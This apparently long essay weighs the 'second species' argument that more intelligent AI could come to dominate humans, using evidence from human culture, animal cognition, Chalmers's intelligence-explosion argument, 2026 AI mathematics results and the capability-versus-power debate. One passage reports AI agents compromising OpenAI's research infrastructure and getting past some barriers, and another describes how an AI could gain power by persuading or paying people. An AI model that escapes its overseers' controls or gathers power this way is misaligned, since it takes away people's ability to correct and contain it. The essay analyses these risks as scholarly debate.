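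John Franklin's Arctic expedition ended even worse. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island in 1846, and all 129 men died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived in that region for generations. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel, and his crew did well. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin's crew was much larger, and the land could not easily have fed so many people. But in both cases, men with normal human brains failed to survive where their neighbours lived. Carlsmith cites Henrich to make a similar point, that a single human with no help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

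Henrich also argued, in a 2004 paper, that a small population can lose skills. His model assumes that in each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, and now and then someone does better than the model they copied. With N people, the average skill changes in each generation by about:

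β × (ln N + 0.58) − α

A larger population has more chances of a lucky improvement, so its skills can grow even though most copies are worse than the original. Skills hold steady when the expression equals zero. This takes about 80 people if α is five times β, about 600 if it is seven times β, and about 4,500 if it is nine times β. Harder skills therefore need far larger groups of people who can learn from one another.

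Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland roughly 12,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that the island's people once made bone tools and ate a lot of fish, but had given up both long before Europeans arrived. Henrich argues that a few thousand isolated people were too few to maintain their most difficult skills.

Many archaeologists disagree. The changes came thousands of years after the island was cut off, and people may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for less work. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that the model's assumptions are doubtful and that evidence from many societies does not show a reliable link between population size and complex technology. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, and more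 complex ones. The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to be strong evidence, but the broader claim that humans depend on inherited knowledge does not rely on it.

The biomass figures support that claim better. Human brains have hardly changed since the 1850s, but humans and their animals have gone from weighing the same as wild mammals to weighing many times more. Humans did this with fertiliser, fossil fuels, better crops and medicine. Vehicles made a similar difference to how much people travel. Milo (2025) multiplied the weight of animals by the distance they move, and found that people on foot account for about six times as much movement as all wild birds, wild land mammals and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. The figure is about 40 times when all forms of human transport are included.

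Recent experiments suggest that other animals have some of the ingredients of cumulative culture. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported on 66 chimpanzees in Zambia that had access to a peanut dispenser, which released nuts only if a chimpanzee pulled out a drawer, held it open and put a wooden ball inside. None of them worked this out in three months, but after the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, 14 others learned to do it. Alice Bridges and colleagues reported a similar result for bumblebees the same year. No bees learned on their own to open a box that took two steps and gave no reward after the first, but some learned after spending time with a trained bee.

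In both experiments, however, humans supplied the innovation. The bees and chimpanzees learned a skill they had failed to invent, but did not improve it. The difference between humans and other animals therefore looks more like one of degree than it did in 2012, but it is still enormous, since no other species has accumulated anything like agriculture.

### Clever animals without control

Greater intelligence doesn't always seem to give a species control over others. AI Impacts lists this as a counterargument to the second species argument, since elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to have dominated them. Carlsmith's chimpanzees and mice are another example. Large brains haven't protected animals from humans either. The sperm whale has the largest brain of any animal, several times heavier than a human one, but whalers killed sperm whales in huge numbers. Bar-On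 and colleagues estimate that hunting has cut the total weight of marine mammals to about a fifth of what it was.

Elephants are smarter than moths but don't control them, partly because the two rarely want the same things. But even if elephants wanted to get rid of moths, they couldn't, because they have no way to pass on a plan, improve it over generations and coordinate millions of elephants to carry it out. This suggests that intelligence lets a species control others only once it is enough to support cumulative culture and large-scale cooperation. Below that level, intelligence may help a species find food or avoid predators without giving it control over others.

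Neanderthals are a harder case because they were so similar to modern humans. Their brains were about as large, and they made sophisticated stone tools and used fire. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Bostrom asked why neither chimpanzees nor Neanderthals flicked humanity's off switch. His answer assumes that Neanderthals and modern humans competed and that intelligence decided the outcome.

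Nobody knows whether modern humans replaced Neanderthals because they were cleverer. Modern humans may have had larger social networks, better tools or more children. Neanderthals already lived in small, scattered groups, and Vaesen and colleagues showed in a 2019 simulation that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck could together have wiped them out within 10,000 years, even without competition. If numbers or luck decided the outcome, modern humans replaced Neanderthals without being any cleverer. Neanderthals also did not vanish completely, because they had children with modern humans, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa still carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA.

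### Whether intelligence helps a species last

Another objection is that intelligence brings power but may not be good for a species in the long run. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that nobody has shown that general intelligence has long-term survival value. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, have existed for at least 2.7 billion years.

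Klotz argues that mass extinctions are a natural test of survival strategies. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about three quarters of all species died out. Small bodies, varied diets, and burrowing or living in water helped animals survive, and researchers who study the event don't list intelligence among the reasons. Klotz also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction today because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. But a large brain may help an individual animal stay alive, as other researchers have found in birds.

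Klotz also describes what he calls the existential risk paradox, which is that intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy in biology that creates threats to the existence of the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture, but only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks that even an artificial general intelligence that shared human goals would inherit this danger.

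Some of the comparisons are unfair because they set *Homo sapiens*, a single species, against whole lineages such as horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria, which contain many species, most of them now extinct. It would be fairer to compare humans with a single species of horseshoe crab, or horseshoe crabs with mammals. Klotz acknowledges that the long-lived groups are the survivors and that many other groups without intelligence have died out. Also, no species alive during past mass extinctions could have seen an asteroid coming. Klotz accepts this too, and calls the possibility that intelligence could prevent extinction the most compelling objection to the argument.

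A species can last a very long time without being able to overcome human opposition, so survival is the wrong measure of power. Horseshoe crabs have outlived the dinosaurs, but people catch hundreds of thousands of them a year and take some of their blood to test medicines for contamination. Cyanobacteria changed the planet more than humans have by adding oxygen to the atmosphere, but they did not choose to and could not have done otherwise. Klotz does not dispute human dominance and says that intelligence gives its owners extraordinary power to get things done.

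The existential risk paradox even depends on that power, since a species can destroy itself with nuclear weapons only if it can build them. Klotz's argument is a good reason to doubt that a more intelligent rival would last for millions of years, but that would do little to protect humans if the rival took control first. New Zealand's moas, giant flightless birds, died out within a few centuries of people arriving, and would have done so even if humanity had later destroyed itself.

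### What a rival would need

The evidence that individual brainpower alone explains human dominance is weak. Stranded explorers had the same brains as the people who conquered continents, but they could not feed themselves. Better brains clearly mattered at some point, because apes have had just as long as humans to build up a culture and have not done so. But the culture those brains made possible seems to have mattered more than individual cleverness.

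A rival would probably need accumulated knowledge too, and some rivals would start with plenty of it. Aliens who could travel between stars would already have accumulated a great deal. Enhanced humans would inherit everything other humans know. Modern AI systems, unlike other animals, can learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of what took humanity thousands of years to work out.

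The explanation from culture therefore doesn't defeat the second species argument, though it may seem to at first. Carlsmith accepts that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and companies, rather than individuals. But he points out that non-human agents could form groups and invent technology too. An organisation made up entirely of AI systems would also not depend on people's limited abilities and values, as human organisations do. How well AI systems can copy themselves and work together is a separate question.

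Culture weakens the comparison with gorillas in one respect. Gorillas had almost no cumulative culture when they faced humans, whereas humans would already have a great deal when they faced a rival. If humans crossed a threshold that no other animal has crossed, a cleverer entity might differ from them only in degree, though even that could be enough for it to dominate them. Klotz notes that among humans, the side with better technology has tended to win over decades or centuries, even though both sides had the same kind of brain. But human societies at a disadvantage have also copied their rivals' tools, found allies and fought back, which gorillas cannot do.

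Carlsmith acknowledges that the simple warning against building more intelligent agents could mislead about the relative importance of individuals and groups, and of intelligence and culture. He adds that the warning might hold only if AI took over a fuller range of human thinking than his own argument requires. A machine that was brilliant at research but could not persuade, trade or organise would lack some of what made humans powerful.

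## Whether minds more capable than human ones are possible

The second step of the argument is that something could have more of the advantages that gave humans control. Much of that control came from culture, but people needed capable minds to create culture and learn from it. If human minds were already about as good as minds can get, a rival might still be more numerous or better equipped, but it couldn't be much cleverer.

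### Why human intelligence is unlikely to be a ceiling

The human brain evolved under limits unrelated to how good thinking can be. It makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, roughly 20 watts. For most of the past few million years, any extra brain tissue had to help our ancestors get enough additional food to fuel it.

A baby's head must fit through the birth canal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that this held back the evolution of larger brains, because a wider canal would make it harder to walk upright. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the main limit is how much energy a mother can supply to a growing fetus. Neither limit would apply to a machine, and MIRI notes that giving an AI system ten times as much computing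 power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips.

Evolution also had little time. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated six or seven million years ago, or about 250,000 generations, and most of the growth in human brains came in the last two or three million years. Natural selection can't plan ahead or start again from a better design, and it didn't select for scientific ability. People are bad at mental arithmetic, yet machines far simpler than a brain can do the same calculations without error.

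Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that humans may be close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. If intelligence rose gradually and civilisation began soon after it became possible, the first species to start one would be only just intelligent enough to do so. *Homo sapiens* lived without farming for a long time, so "soon" is a loose description, but that delay is short by evolutionary standards.

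People who think no mind could be more capable than a human one rarely argue for it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell criticises a report by prominent AI researchers that called superhuman robots probably impossible. He found no evidence for this in the report, and asks what could possibly show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the limit were exactly at the human level, though none of this shows how far above humans a mind could be.

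### Neurons and chips

Computers have very different physical limits from brains. The figures below are approximate.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling speed | Up to 120 metres per second | 200 million metres per second in optical fibre |
| Working rate | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times per second | A transistor can switch billions of times per second |
| Working memory | About four items at once | Terabytes in a single large machine |
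| Size | About 1.3 litres | Can fill many buildings |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts for one Nvidia H100 chip |

Signalling speed affects how large a mind can be, because distant parts have to exchange information quickly to work on the same thought. The fastest human nerves would take just over a thousandth of a second to carry a signal 15 centimetres, about the width of a brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels 250 kilometres.

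MIRI estimates that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. This doesn't mean that a computer could think ten million times faster than a person, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of others and does far more each time it fires than a transistor does when it switches. It is fairer to compare computers with the whole brain. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching the brain would probably take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough. One H100 chip, released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, though it uses 35 times as much power as a brain. Large AI companies own hundreds of thousands of such chips.

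Carlsmith added that his estimate assumes the right software, which might be very hard to write. The comparison shows that hardware is no obstacle to a mind faster or larger than a human one, but it does not show that anyone knows how to build such a mind.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain. If it ran 10,000 times faster than the original, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

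A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group across many fields. It would be like a company or a scientific community, but much larger or better organised.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and much cleverer. This form is the hardest to imagine, but a comparison with animals helps. Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, doubted that a dog would ever reach a human insight, however fast it thought. There may likewise be ideas that humans cannot reach.

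*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects examples of things people can't learn to do. In one, the AI researcher Yann LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting them in a random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun argues that the child would never see normally, because the brain expects neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture. Some neural networks that don't assume this would learn equally well from the original order or the scrambled one. Another example is telling from a photograph of the back of the eye whether someone smokes, which AI systems can do.

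These skills are too narrow to amount to superintelligence, but they show that human minds have blind spots that other kinds of mind need not share. Bostrom also expected that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

### Chalmers's argument

It is one thing for better minds to be possible, and another for anyone to be able to build them. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that people could in *The Singularity* (2010), which turns I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into an explicit argument. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine that matches an ordinary person, "AI+" for one that beats everyone, and "AI++" for one that surpasses the cleverest person by roughly the margin that separates people from mice. He then argues for three premises:

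- People will build AI, probably within centuries.
- AI+ will follow within decades of AI.
- AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

All three apply only if nothing prevents it, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people would choose not to go ahead.

He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so a close enough simulation of it would behave like a person. He judges intelligence purely by behaviour, which avoids the question of whether the simulation would be conscious. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. This argument is weaker than it sounds because evolution may have needed enormous luck, and only planets where it succeeded would have anyone to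 ask the question.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, and neither is brain emulation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, or give it more data to learn from. To reject this premise, one would have to believe that people can create intelligence up to the human level but no higher.

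The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that when designers become more intelligent, the systems they can design improve by at least the same proportion. If each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the newest system after 49 generations will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21%, no matter how many generations follow.

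### Whether self-improvement runs into diminishing returns

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. His main evidence that gains would not shrink was that Turing was only somewhat better at design than other people, yet he helped create the computer, while most people created nothing comparable.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad finds this far too little to support such an ambitious claim. Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his success is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Many people cleverer than Turing designed no computers, so intelligence and skill at design may not rise together.

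Thorstad is willing to grant that machines might reach roughly human intelligence. He objects to the idea that they would then rapidly improve far beyond it, because research usually gets harder as a field matures. In the United States, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

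Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If engineers made the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time instantaneous, the whole process would run only ten times faster, because the remaining steps would take as long as before. If an AI system designed better chips in an hour, production would still have to wait until someone built a factory.

Thorstad's last argument is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

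The chess example is less discouraging than it looks, because steady gains in Elo points, which measure players' strength, multiply a program's advantage. A player with a 400-point rating lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and one with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. Over several decades, steady gains took chess programs from the level of weak amateurs to far beyond the world champion. Chalmers himself warned that whether intelligence "explodes" depends on the scale used to measure it.

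The figures on computer chips also support both sides. Although each researcher achieved less, chips kept improving exponentially because companies spent far more on research. AI systems that did research could supply much of that extra effort. Thorstad is right that a single anecdote about Turing can't settle whether this would be enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, which is an empirical question.

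Chalmers also replies that machines could gain speed even if they gained little intelligence. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of work by their designers. If the designers run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. The laws of physics would stop it long before that, but perhaps only after machines had become much faster than people.

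Thorstad does not say that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, and he accepts that diminishing returns may do little to prevent modest advances. His objection is therefore strong against the claim that superintelligence would arrive suddenly, but weak against the claim that it is possible. The second species argument depends only on the claim that it is possible, so it would still apply if machines overtook people slowly, over a century of ordinary research.

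### What AI achieved in mathematics in 2026

Machines surpassed the best humans at some narrow tasks years ago. MIRI describes how AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to beating any human in three days, without training on human games. Open problems in mathematics are a better test because they have no fixed set of moves, and generations of experts have failed to solve many of them.

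In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 coordinated AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October, it released hundreds more results from an internal model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent.

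*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372 of them. It fully solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing power. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

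The greatest success came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. It is the claim that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one particular line. A month earlier, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that these zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Human experts have worked through that earlier proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

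Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. They compared the theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, in case the code proved something subtly different. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, including two that have themselves been proven never to accept a false proof.

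Hardly anyone expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be proved so soon. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecasting site Metaculus had projected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Forecasts like these show that people have poor intuitions about the limits of machines.

### What success in mathematics shows about general ability

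Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that a brilliant mathematician guided Claude for months. Alpöge agrees that he set the direction, by finding a simpler setting where two ideas worked together and then the right way to apply them to the real problem. But he also wrote, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

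The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone, even though most of those problems are less famous. The model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, but no human mathematician has solved hundreds of open problems across most areas of mathematics.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on the ability needed to produce the proof. A bulldozer is no less of an achievement because a gorilla can't understand it. But a proof can also be hard to follow because it is clumsy, and Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify his a great deal.

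It is less clear whether this ability extends beyond mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try a huge number of approaches and learn from the ones that work. Peace negotiation would be harder to learn this way, because the results take years to appear and people may never agree on whether a negotiation succeeded. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding.

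Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. If he is right, success in mathematics makes Chalmers's third premise more plausible, because an AI that is better at AI research could build one that is better still.

The results show that an AI can surpass the best human experts at difficult abstract reasoning. They don't show that a superintelligence exists, because mathematics is only one field. But they are stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero's victories that one is possible, because Claude is a general-purpose system that also writes, programs and answers questions, whereas AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

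### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. One person may be better with shapes and another with people, and no single ranking captures both.

Russell replies that a machine could surpass humans in every dimension that matters, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. He also objects that Kelly's reasoning implies humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory, even for sequences of digits. Chimpanzees are vulnerable to humans whether or not humans count as smarter in Kelly's sense.

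An animal can outperform people at one mental task without being as intelligent overall. Clark's nutcracker, a bird, hides seeds in thousands of places and finds many of them months later, which few people could do without a map. Chimpanzees' performance on memory tests is a weaker example, because later experiments found that people could match the best-known chimpanzee with enough practice.

Kelly is right that no single number measures intelligence, as the uneven abilities of current AI systems illustrate. But the argument doesn't depend on one, and Chalmers restates his own version using separate abilities. It requires only an ability that helps its owner create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The strength of these links is an open question, and Chalmers expects them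 to be weaker for wisdom than for calculation.

### Whether machines can be generally intelligent

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that machines cannot have general intelligence. They say human intelligence belongs to a complex system formed by the brain and body. The parts of such a system keep changing how they affect one another, and its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith say that mathematics can't model such systems accurately enough to predict what they will do. A computer can only run mathematical models, so they conclude that no computer can have human-like intelligence. They think language is a clear example, because a conversation can continue in any number of ways.

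Thorstad calls such doubts well taken but controversial, since many AI researchers expect machines to reach the human level. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a thing can't be built if it can't be modelled exactly. Engineers build aeroplanes even though nobody can predict exactly how air will swirl around a wing, and aeroplanes don't work like birds. Chalmers answered earlier sceptics similarly, writing that an AI system need not be a conventional computer. If the brain relied on some unusual physical process, people could try to build a machine that used the same one.

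Modern AI systems also learn from examples, so their builders don't have to write down a mathematical theory of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that such systems only repeat patterns from their training and will fail when the world changes. This objection is serious for social and political life, where the past is often a poor guide. It is harder to defend for mathematics after 2026, because AI solved problems for which nobody had written down solutions.

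Yampolskiy argues that human intelligence isn't fully general, and that a machine could be dangerous without being fully general either if it surpassed humans in just a few strategic areas.

### Limits from physics and computation

Some limits apply to every possible mind. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so 20 watts could erase almost 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, as in Carlsmith's estimate, and each operation erases a thousand bits. Then 20 watts could support more than 6,000 times as many operations. Engineers may never get close to this limit, but a machine could use far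 more than 20 watts.

Other limits come from the problems themselves. For some problems, every known exact method takes roughly twice as long with each item added. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 20 doublings multiply the time needed by about a million. Turing also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

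So a superintelligence could not know or calculate everything. But people can't solve these problems exactly either. They rely on shortcuts, and another mind could have better ones. Yampolskiy cites a finding about the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of towns. People are good at this, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining town. Human ability in this case reflects what people are used to rather than a limit on what any mind could do.

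### Extraterrestrials and enhanced humans

Minds more capable than human ones may already exist on other planets. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation that spread at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age. Yet astronomers have found no sign of one. This is some evidence against easily visible civilisations that expand across whole galaxies, but much weaker evidence against quiet or distant ones. Jason Wright and colleagues calculated in 2018 that the share of the search space covered by radio searches was about the same as a small swimming pool's share of the water in Earth's oceans. Intelligent life may also be extremely rare. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord found, also in 2018, that given how uncertain scientists are about the origin of life, there is a substantial chance that humans are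 alone in the observable universe. Even if they are, that would show only that such minds seldom evolve, not that people couldn't build one. The lack of visible civilisations also doesn't suggest that AI usually destroys its makers, because an AI that did so could itself spread across the galaxy.

Humans could also become more capable by changing themselves. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that parents who chose the best of ten embryos could gain about 11 IQ points, if scientists could read the relevant genes much better than they can now. Repeating this over generations could produce people cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, but it would take decades. Chalmers also considers drugs, surgery and computer implants, but expects the slowness of biological tissue to limit them all. To keep up with machines, he writes in *Mind Uploading* (2014), people would probably have to give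 up their biological brains completely, by replacing them piece by piece or by scanning them and emulating them on a computer. That is a long way off. In 2024, scientists published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Even a perfect map of connections would leave out much of how each neuron behaves. If emulation did work, an emulated person could run on faster hardware, which would immediately open the way to Bostrom's speed superintelligence without anyone having to understand how intelligence works.

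## How far greater intelligence turns into greater power

Even if people build a mind far more capable than their own, it will be more powerful than humanity only if it can turn its capability into control over what happens. Some critics of the second species argument think that even a large advantage in capability would give it little additional control.

### The case for separating capability from power

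In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without taking it over. They distinguish a system's capability (how well it does a task) from its power (how far it can change its environment). In their view, people who fear superintelligence treat any growth in capability as growth in power.

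Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is human history. People today have much the same brains and bodies as people in the Stone Age, but new knowledge, tools and institutions have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. They remark that by Stone Age standards, modern humans are already superintelligent.

This makes superintelligence hard to define. A clerk with a spreadsheet would count as superintelligent if the standard were a person without tools, but a standard based on the best people with the best tools keeps rising, because those tools include AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI easily beats people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks allow such an advantage, and they expect trained teams with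 simple software to keep up with AI at forecasting elections.

They also argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems the delay causes. If an AI system designed a perfect replacement tomorrow, the design would join many other good ideas that nobody has managed to carry out. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly scorn writers who assume AGI would magically remove the constraints of human institutions.

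Together, these points make a serious case against the third step of the argument. An AI system would start with only the power people gave it, and they could take that power back. People adopt new technology slowly, and factors other than the system's intelligence would limit its power.

### Whether AI can use the same tools

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that tools and institutions explain most of human power, and the evidence from stranded explorers supports them. But AI systems can use tools too. A gorilla can't operate a bulldozer, whereas AI agents already write programs, use other software and run experiments. If human power comes mostly from tools and institutions that anyone with the right skills can use, an AI system with those skills could acquire that power much faster than humans did.

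Another weakness in the claim that AI improves both sides of the comparison is that a person with an AI tool, though better off than a person without one, may not be better than the tool alone. Chess players discovered this early. In 2005, two American amateurs working with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters could also use computers. For some years afterwards, a person and a program together could outplay a program alone, but as the programs improved, the person had less and less to add.

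Institutions are harder for a machine to use than bulldozers, because people control courts, banks and armies. An AI system can't sign a contract in its own right, but it could pay or persuade people to act for it. Companies also have reasons to give it authority, since a firm that checks every decision an AI makes will be slower than a competitor that doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people should refuse to hand over that authority. Their thesis is partly a recommendation, and their guide says the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external. The advice is sensible, but people would need it only if capable AI could become powerful without such limits. The essay therefore gives stronger reasons to think that humans can keep control than that they will.

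A machine may also get past external limits through skill. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training, restored it with much tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Both sides in this dispute can cite the incident, because the agents had the skill to get through some of the barriers, but OpenAI still controlled the computers they ran on.

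*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually and still differ from those of earlier technologies. Electricity spread slowly too, but unlike AI, it can't make plans. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

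Intelligence brings little advantage in some situations. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw every game, even against a superintelligence. Draughts allows more skill, but the best humans came close to perfect play. In 1992, the world champion Marion Tinsley beat the program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, and his colleagues later proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

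Nobody knows how much of real life has a low ceiling on what greater intelligence can achieve. Someone who wants to get through a locked steel door has a few good options, and a genius may not find a better one than a burglar would. Designing a vaccine leaves more room for intelligence to help, because there are far more possible designs than anyone could try.

Chaotic systems limit prediction in another way. In these systems, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so a small error soon swamps the forecast. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, used pinball as an example in 2023. Suppose every bounce makes an error in the ball's position five times larger. After n bounces, the error is:

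initial error × 5ⁿ

If someone knew where the ball was to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces would be about 2.4 centimetres, nearly the width of the ball. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. The weather is chaotic too, and meteorologists think detailed forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks, however good the computer.

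But an agent can often control a system without being able to predict its behavior. A good pinball player keeps the ball in play for a long time by reacting with the flippers, and a thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. The physical limits on predicting chaotic systems also apply to humans. Chaos would stop a superintelligence from planning a war in detail years ahead, but the human generals opposing it couldn't do so either, and they would probably react more slowly.

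Some knowledge also takes time to acquire. To find out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, researchers have to wait ten years. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam might think of general relativity by the third frame, though only as one hypothesis among others. Newton's theory fits a falling apple just as well, and astronomers had to photograph stars near the sun during the 1919 eclipse to compare the two theories' predictions about light.

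A more intelligent researcher can learn more from each experiment. By 2022, AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, while laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 in about fifty years. But AlphaFold learned from those laboratory results and couldn't have made its predictions without them.

Materials are another constraint. The Manhattan Project spent only about 4% of its money on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, and more than 80% on the huge plants that produced uranium and plutonium. A superintelligent physicist might have reduced both costs, but would still have needed uranium. Intelligence can sometimes find a substitute for a scarce material, though. When the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates during the First World War, German chemists used nitrogen from the air instead, which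 kept the army supplied with munitions.

These limits apply to humans as well as machines. They reduce what a superintelligence could do in absolute terms, but they weaken the second species argument only if they are so tight that the more intelligent side would have hardly any advantage over the other.

### Skill against material in chess

Chess allows an unusually exact comparison between skill and resources, because players can measure both. Elo ratings predict a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2, with this formula:

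expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

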